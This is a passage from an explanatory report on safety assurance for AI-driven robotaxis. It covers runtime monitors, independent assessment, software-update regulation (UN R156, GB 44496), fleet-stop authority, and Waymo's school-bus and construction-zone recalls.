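The taxi project's runtime check does much less than the planner, so engineers can specify it more exactly. One rule might require every path to stay at least half a metre from any detected object. Another might require that the taxi always be able to stop before reaching anything in its way. A third could limit its speed beside parked cars near a school, even when no child is visible.

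*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes FAME, a framework that turns formal rules of this kind into a monitor. The monitor checks the AI component's output and logs every violation, and engineers can trace each decision back to a safety goal. FAME's developers present the monitor as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262. Unlike a large neural network, the monitor follows rules that an engineer can read and test one by one.

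Engineers first test the check with paths just inside and just outside each limit, such as paths that pass an object at 49 and 51 centimetres. They then feed it thousands of paths they know are dangerous, including rare ones the planner hasn't yet produced. They also send late, empty and corrupted paths, and measure how quickly the taxi begins its safe stop.

Testing the check on safe paths matters as much as testing it on dangerous ones. At ten paths a second, the check examines 36,000 an hour. If it wrongly rejected one safe path in 10,000, each taxi would brake or change course needlessly three or four times an hour, and the car behind might hit it. Loosening the rules reduces these false alarms but lets through more dangerous paths, so the company has to set limits for both kinds of error.

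Even a check that passes all these tests can't catch errors in a perception system that it shares with the planner.

Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 hours and the check misses one in 100 of these paths. If the two fail independently, a dangerous path reaches the controls once in a million hours. But if a fifth of the dangerous paths arise because the shared perception system missed an object, and the check misses all of those, a dangerous path reaches the controls about once in 48,000 hours, more than 20 times as often.

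Engineers can test whether a safety check depends only on the shared list of objects by deleting a pedestrian from the list while leaving the pedestrian in the simulated scene. A check that uses only the list will approve a path through the pedestrian, but one that also uses raw lidar or radar readings may detect a solid object in the road, even if it can't identify it. This second source should not use the same base model, and engineers should test it in rain, glare and darkness, which could affect both sources at once.

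### Who should judge the evidence

The company knows its system best and can do the most detailed technical review. It also loses money for every month the release is late.

UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, who may work for the same company as the development team. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, written by a principal contributor to the standard, explains that this assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. Experts within the development team do the substantive technical assessment. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology* likewise describes a combination of self-assessment and independent assessment.

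This kind of audit can reveal a claim that lacks evidence. It is less likely to reveal that the simulator's pedestrians stop too readily, because the safety case would still contain complete, traceable results from that simulator. When a company builds a driverless taxi on a model it didn't train, there is a good case for an outside assessor who can choose new scenes and rerun the tests. The assessor also needs access to the frozen planner and the runtime check. Because the company would still be paying the assessor, the carmaker should approve the choice of assessor and receive the full report directly.

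A regulator doesn't depend on the company for its income, and can compel every company to report in the same way. It may lack the engineers to examine a large model in depth, but it can collect data that no private assessor could get from the company's competitors. American companies have to report crashes to NHTSA but not the miles they drive, which is why IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. Infobae reports that federal records list 797 Waymo crashes in six months, a number that means little without the mileage and the severity of each crash. Teoh and colleagues also consider their method of reading every crash description unsustainable as fleets grow. Requiring companies to report their driverless mileage would be an easy improvement.

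In the taxi project, the outside assessor records 200 scenes after the planner is finished and keeps them from the developers. The company, the carmaker and the assessor agree in writing what counts as a failure before the test. If the planner fails, the company may not replace the difficult scenes with easier ones. The carmaker can withhold its approval until a new version passes on scenes that the developers have not seen.

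## Controlling changes, faults and recalls after release

The carmaker in the driverless-taxi project approves one planner for one set of streets. Within weeks, the driving-software company will want to correct a fault and the operator will want to open a new district. The base model's developer may publish a better version. Any of these changes can make some of the safety evidence out of date, so the companies need to agree beforehand who decides whether to make a change and which tests to repeat.

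### Six kinds of change

In the table, "software company" means the driving-software company, and "assessor" means the outside assessor who keeps test scenes hidden from the developers.

| What changes | Proposes | Tests | Approves | Releases | Can reverse it | Safety case to redo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt or setting | Software company or operator | Software company | Carmaker; within agreed limits, software company | Software company | Software company, within minutes | Claims that depend on the setting |
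| Runtime check | Software company | Software company, assessor | Carmaker | Software company | Software company | Claims about dangerous paths and false alarms; tests of the complete car |
| Student model | Software company | Software company, assessor | Carmaker | Software company | Software company, by reinstalling the old student | Adapted model and complete system |
| Training data | Software company or its labelling supplier | Software company | Software company | Nobody, until a new student is ready | Software company, by retraining without the data | Claims about the data; the rest when a new student is ready |
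| Base model | Model developer or software company | Software company, assessor | Carmaker | Software company, through a new student | Software company, if it kept the old files | Nearly all of it |
| Operational design domain | Operator or software company | Software company, assessor | Carmaker; also the authority, if its permit names the area | Operator | Operator, at once, by leaving the area | Hazards, how often they occur, and tests of the complete car |

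The size of a change does not reliably predict its effect. In DrivingBench, whether some models would drive at all depended on how the instructions were worded, so adding one sentence to a prompt can matter more than adding many training clips.

Engineers need to retest a new student model everywhere, including at junctions and in lane changes that nobody meant to alter. They can test a new rule in the runtime check more narrowly. But if they loosen a rule, the check may let through paths that the planner was already proposing but the car had never driven.

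Changes can also interact. If a release contains a new student model and a looser check, engineers should test each one alone as well as both together, or they won't know which to reverse when something goes wrong.

### When a hosted model changes silently

Suppose the taxis also used a hosted model to advise on unusual scenes, and its developer replaced the model without notice. No one in the project would have proposed, tested or approved the change. Every file in the cars would still have the same hash, so the version record would show no change. If the new model failed to warn about flooded roads, engineers could not compare it with the old one or switch back, because they never had the old weights.

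An unannounced change to a labeller does damage more slowly. If it happens halfway through a batch of recordings, the labels follow two standards, and the student model trains on both.

The company can look for such changes by sending the model the same 300 scenes every day. If a change affects one answer in 100, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 300 will differ. If it affects one in 10,000, the chance is only 3%. Many hosted models also vary their answers to the same scene, so engineers may have to repeat each scene and compare how often each answer appears.

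When the test shows a change, the company can only switch off the adviser and ask the developer what happened. The planner therefore has to be safe without the adviser from the start.

### UN Regulation 156

The main international rule on changing a car's software after approval is *UN Regulation No 156*, from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum for vehicle rules. It has been in force since January 22, 2021, and the EU has made it part of its whole-vehicle approval (EUR-Lex).

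The regulation requires a manufacturer to have a software update management system, which is a set of procedures for identifying, checking and recording updates. An authority examines these procedures and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years.

The UN text (2021) defines software as the digital data and instructions in a car's electronic control systems. A model's weights are digital data, so a new student model is a software update even if the code is unchanged. A package that changes only settings is also an update.

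Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects any system that an authority has approved, whether it adds or alters functions, and whether the earlier test results still cover the vehicle. The manufacturer can give the software relevant to each approval an identifier, called an RXSWIN. If a change leads the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one, the manufacturer must update the identifier. For other changes, the identifier stays the same, but the manufacturer must still record them.

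The manufacturer therefore judges first whether a change matters. After retraining a planner, it is safer to assume that the old results no longer cover the vehicle, but asking for an extension with every monthly release would be slow. The manufacturer could instead ask the authority to accept the test suggested for the model licence, which requires a new version to stay within agreed limits on an agreed set of scenes.

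For each update, the manufacturer must record its purpose, the systems it may affect, whether anyone sought approval for it, and confirmation that it passed its tests. The manufacturer must also keep the material that an authority inspects available for ten years after production ends. In the earlier example, the last car stays on the road for 15 years, so a careful manufacturer would keep its records at least five years longer than required.

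The regulation also requires that a car can return to its previous software, or reach a safe state, if an update fails or stops halfway. This requirement does not cover a planner that installs correctly but then drives past stopped school buses, so the project needs its own rule for going back to the old version.

A change to a hosted model may fall outside the regulation, because the car receives no software package. An authority could argue that the carmaker must still identify how its car depends on other systems, as the regulation requires for an updated system. But a carmaker that wants to control such changes should do so by contract.

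The forum has since amended the regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, a manufacturer that updates registered cars now needs an identifier for every approval it assesses in the process, unless it plans no updates for the approved system.

### British, Chinese and American practice

Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), audits manufacturers under the regulation. It reviews their management systems and interviews the people involved, as VCA's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* explains. The audit can show that a manufacturer has a sound procedure for judging updates, but the agency doesn't test-drive cars with each new planner.

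China's mandatory national standard on software updates, GB 44496-2024, resembles the UN regulation and has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Carmakers must also file updates with the industry ministry before releasing them. An update that changes approved characteristics needs more than a filing, and one that affects automated driving at Level 3 or above needs the ministry's approval. Carmakers may not use an update to hide a defect.

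The United States has no approval step for updates. A company can install a new planner in its whole fleet overnight, and federal law requires it to act only if it finds a safety defect. Companies can therefore correct faults quickly, but outsiders may not examine an update until something has gone wrong.

### Who may stop the fleet

An operator can stop a fleet by refusing new trips, withdrawing the cars from some roads, or ordering every car to pull over. Pulling over at once may not be the safest option, because 3,000 taxis that halt wherever they are could block ambulances and strand passengers beside fast traffic. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mentions that Waymo cars shut down during a power outage in San Francisco, when blocked streets are especially harmful.

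Withdrawing from some roads is often the better choice. On April 20, 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road and drove on at a lower speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo stopped its cars that same day from driving when and where faster roads had a higher risk of flooding. It used weather controls and map changes, so it didn't have to wait for new driving software. Four days later, Waymo decided to recall 3,791 driving systems.

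Such a restriction works only as well as the company can predict the hazard. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. NHTSA (2026) also told Waymo to amend its recall report because the report described an interim remedy but no final one.

According to Waymo's recall documents, the company's Field Safety Committee can restrict where the cars drive or order an urgent repair, and its Safety Board decides on recalls. This division is sensible because the people who have to act within hours don't first have to settle whether a fault is legally a defect.

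Public authorities can also intervene. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can restrict a company's permit. Rules that California adopted in 2026 also let emergency officials electronically tell a company to move its fleet out of an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A car at 17 mph covers about 900 metres in that time, so the operator has to automate its response. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures to the new UN rules on automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

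Under the taxi project's contract, the operator carries out any order to halt new trips, whichever company gives it, because the operator knows where each car is and who is inside. Each company that can order a halt keeps someone on duty day and night who can give or receive the order without asking a manager.

### Should the model developer have a remote veto?

A remote veto would let the developer of the base model stop every vehicle that uses its model or one derived from it. The main argument for it is that the developer may learn of a fault first. If a robot maker reports that the model overlooks people in wheelchairs, the developer could stop the taxis that use it before one hits somebody. The developer might also know of fleets whose operators don't know of each other, and could warn or stop them all at once. The driving-software company may be slower to take a warning seriously because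 it loses money while its taxis stand still.

But the developer doesn't know whether a taxi is in a tunnel, on a level crossing or carrying a passenger to hospital, or whether the runtime check already catches the fault. It may not even know whether the fault survived distillation. A false alarm would take away a service that people depend on, and a city could lose several fleets at once if they all used the same base model.

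A veto also creates a security risk, because an attacker who stole the developer's key could halt every fleet at once. The companies would have to protect the veto system for as long as the cars ran. The developer might also want to stop a customer for reasons unrelated to safety, as OpenAI's dispute with the owner of Cursor showed. The developer of an open model such as Alpamayo has no veto, since it has no connection to the cars.

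The arguments against letting the developer stop the taxis itself are stronger. It can get most of the benefit from a right to issue warnings that the other companies must answer. For example, the contract could give the driving-software company two hours to answer an urgent warning with evidence that the taxis aren't affected. If it doesn't, the operator stops accepting new trips. The operator can then act quickly on what the developer knows, while the people who can see the cars decide how to stop them.

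### A better score with 40 new failures

Suppose the company tests a planner built from a new base model on 10,000 scenarios. It passes 200 that the old planner failed and fails 40 that the old one passed, so its pass rate is 1.6 percentage points higher. This gain is very unlikely to be due to chance, because two equally good planners would split the 240 changed results about evenly.

A new release may fail in 40 hazardous scenarios that the old planner handled. The overall score counts every scenario equally, so avoiding one needless stop offsets hitting one child. Engineers could sort the scenarios whose results changed by their worst likely outcome.

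| Worst likely outcome | Newly passed | Newly failed |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 12 | 3 |
| Minor injury or damage | 48 | 9 |
| Needless stop or discomfort | 140 | 28 |
| **Total** | **200** | **40** |

The new planner still looks better in every row. But some scenarios are much more common on real roads than others, so the board should estimate the change in risk:

ΔR = Σ fᵢ hᵢ cᵢ

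Here fᵢ is how often scenario i occurs per million miles, and hᵢ is the expected harm if the planner fails. cᵢ is 1 for a new failure, −1 for a new pass and 0 if nothing changed.

Suppose the 12 serious scenarios that the new planner fixes each occur once in 10 million miles, the 3 that it newly fails each occur once in a million, and all 15 are equally harmful. The new planner would then avoid 1.2 serious failures per million miles but add 3. A fleet of 3,000 taxis, each driving 200 miles a day, would have about one more serious failure every day than with the old planner.

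The test set is probably biased in favour of the new planner. Companies add scenes in which earlier versions failed, so the set has many scenes that expose the old planner's weaknesses and few that expose the new one's.

A safety board could use this rule:

1. Run the 240 changed scenarios ten times with each planner, and set aside those whose results vary by chance.
2. Reject the release if a confirmed new failure could seriously hurt someone, unless the complete car with its runtime check handles the scenario safely or the operator can keep the taxis away from it.
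3. Find the causes of the other new failures. Reject the release if a group of them has no explanation, because the fault may extend to situations outside the test set.
4. Estimate ΔR for all scenarios together, and separately for children, cyclists and people near school buses. Continue only if the risk does not rise for any of them.
5. Release the planner in stages, like the first version, with the old one ready to reinstall.

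The drawback of the second step is that rejecting the new planner keeps the old one, with its 12 serious failures, in use. It still makes sense to treat the old and new failures differently, because the company knows about the old ones and can often restrict the taxis to avoid them, whereas the three new ones may be the first sign of a wider problem. If the old failures are common and the operator can't avoid them, the board should instead look for a restriction that makes the new planner acceptable.

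### How an improved prediction method led to Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On August 20, 2025, Waymo began releasing software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes identified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus. The car then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

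This account comes from Waymo's description of the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The feature had been in the cars earlier without causing this behaviour, so the fault arose from combining it with the new prediction method. Testing either one alone might not have revealed the fault.

Waymo broadly deployed the release in mid-September. Through its own monitoring, Waymo found the first known event, which occurred on September 22. Police issued 12 citations related to the fault between September 25 and November 14. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 after media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

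On October 30, the Field Safety Committee decided to send a correction without waiting for the next regular release. Waymo installed it in stages between November 5 and November 17. The Safety Board decided to conduct a recall on December 2, after all 3,067 affected systems had received the new software. Waymo knew of no collisions.

The correction changed the car's priorities so that it no longer puts moving out of the way ahead of staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo could presumably also have removed the fault by returning to the old prediction method, but it would have lost whatever the new one improved.

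Neither this recall report nor the one on construction zones shows whether a general-purpose model contributed. Waymo has said that its driver uses a foundation model to predict what other road users will do. But the school-bus report doesn't identify the component that changed or describe how Waymo had trained it.

### From the first report to the repair

Monitoring may be what first reveals a fault, as on September 22, or someone outside the company may find it. Austin's school district, for example, had its own evidence because its buses carry cameras that record cars passing their stop arms.

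The company's first task is to preserve the logs before the car overwrites them. NHTSA's demands to Waymo after the school-bus incidents are a useful checklist. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for video from at least 30 seconds before each possible violation until at least 30 seconds after it, alongside the car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users. For every relevant design change since March 2020, it asked for the software versions before and after, the reason for the change, and whether Waymo had withdrawn the old version. It also asked about changes planned for the next 120 days.

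NHTSA defined the system under investigation to include software and data "on or off the vehicle" that contribute to its operation. On a plain reading, that could cover a hosted adviser and possibly a teacher model on a server. A company that doesn't answer NHTSA fully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

Engineers then try to reproduce the fault using the exact version that was in the car, with the same settings and input timing. If they succeed, they can compare the base model, teacher and student, as they would to settle liability. They also have to consider compression, the rest of the car and any remote assistance.

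| What the engineers find | Where the fault probably arose |
|---|---|
| The base model, the teacher and the student all misjudge the scene | Base model |
| The base model judges it correctly, but the teacher doesn't | Fine-tuning |
| The teacher drives safely, but the student doesn't | Distillation |
| The student drives safely until engineers compress it for the car | Compression |
| The compressed student proposes a safe path, but the car does something else | Integration, such as a late message or a faulty runtime check |
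| The software stops correctly and a person tells it to go | Remote assistance |

If the base model can't produce paths, engineers can ask it what is in the scene and whether the car should wait. The table is only a starting point, because a fault can have more than one cause. In Waymo's school-bus fault, the useful question was which change would remove the behaviour, and probably at least two changes would have.

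A case from Austin shows why the table includes its last row. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing and two stop arms out. The car sent a query to a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. These are preliminary findings from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Retraining the planner would not prevent a person from giving a wrong answer. The software still played a part because it needed a person to confirm signals that were plainly visible to human drivers, although five of them also drove past the bus.

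While the engineers investigate, the driving-software company warns the carmaker and the operator, who may need to restrict the taxis before anyone knows the cause. If the fault seems to come from the base model, the company also tells the model's developer and sends it the scene. If the model's weights are open, the company has no duty to do this, but other users' software may have the same fault.

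The manufacturer reports crashes and defects to the authority. NHTSA's *Investigation PE26001* (2026) records that Waymo told the agency about the Santa Monica crash the same day and filed the required crash report five days later. US rules also require the manufacturer to report a defect separately, within five working days of deciding that it affects safety. A company can postpone that decision, and with it the reporting deadline, by continuing to analyse the fault, so a safety board should set a date by which it will decide on the evidence it has.

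A software recall is mainly a legal procedure, and no car has to visit a workshop. Waymo owned all the affected cars, so it had no other owners to notify. If a carmaker had sold the same software to private owners, some might have put off the update, and the carmaker would have had to track which cars still ran the old version.

Installing a remedy does not prove that it works. On November 9, 2026, NHTSA announced that it was investigating whether the school-bus correction was adequate. The investigation covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the correction, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Both accounts can be true, because Waymo may have needed several more changes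 after November 2025. The later incidents could also have different causes, such as the wrong answer in Austin.

### Construction zones and repeated repairs

On April 11, 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned motorway construction zone. Five similar events followed on April 19. The Field Safety Committee began meeting the next day and restricted motorway driving until Waymo had improved how it tracks and responds to closures.

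On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes closed for construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the cars wrongly prioritizing other motorway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". On May 19, the committee restricted motorway driving again, this time until Waymo had found and dealt with the root causes. On June 8, the Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 systems.

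The "and/or" covers two faults that need different repairs. A car that doesn't recognise a construction zone needs better perception, while one that recognises it and enters anyway needs different priorities. Waymo's remedy addressed both faults and also made the cars slow down when they might be in such a zone. Waymo installed it between June 16 and June 29, and began to resume motorway driving on June 25.

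On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic on a motorway in San Francisco. On November 11, California's DMV called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and banned them from the state's motorways, as The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports. Waymo also restricted motorway driving elsewhere.

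Waymo filed two recalls on November 19, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One concerned closed motorway lanes, and Waymo said the next day that it was still working on the remedy. The other concerned officers directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had finished the update for that second recall on November 6.

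Waymo's first response in April dealt mainly with closures it could know about in advance, but in May its cars drove between cones. A company that tests a remedy only on the incidents that prompted it is likely to miss the next variation of the problem. Tests for construction zones could include missing signs, fallen cones, closures that began an hour ago and police cars instead of barriers.

In both the school-bus and construction-zone recalls, Waymo's software could put one reasonable aim, such as not blocking a bus, ahead of a more important one. None of the school-bus events led to a collision, so a runtime check that looks only for collisions might have approved every path. The taxi project's check therefore needs explicit rules for stopped school buses and closed lanes. The DMV has set a similar test for Waymo and will keep the ban until the company provides evidence that its cars can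 detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.
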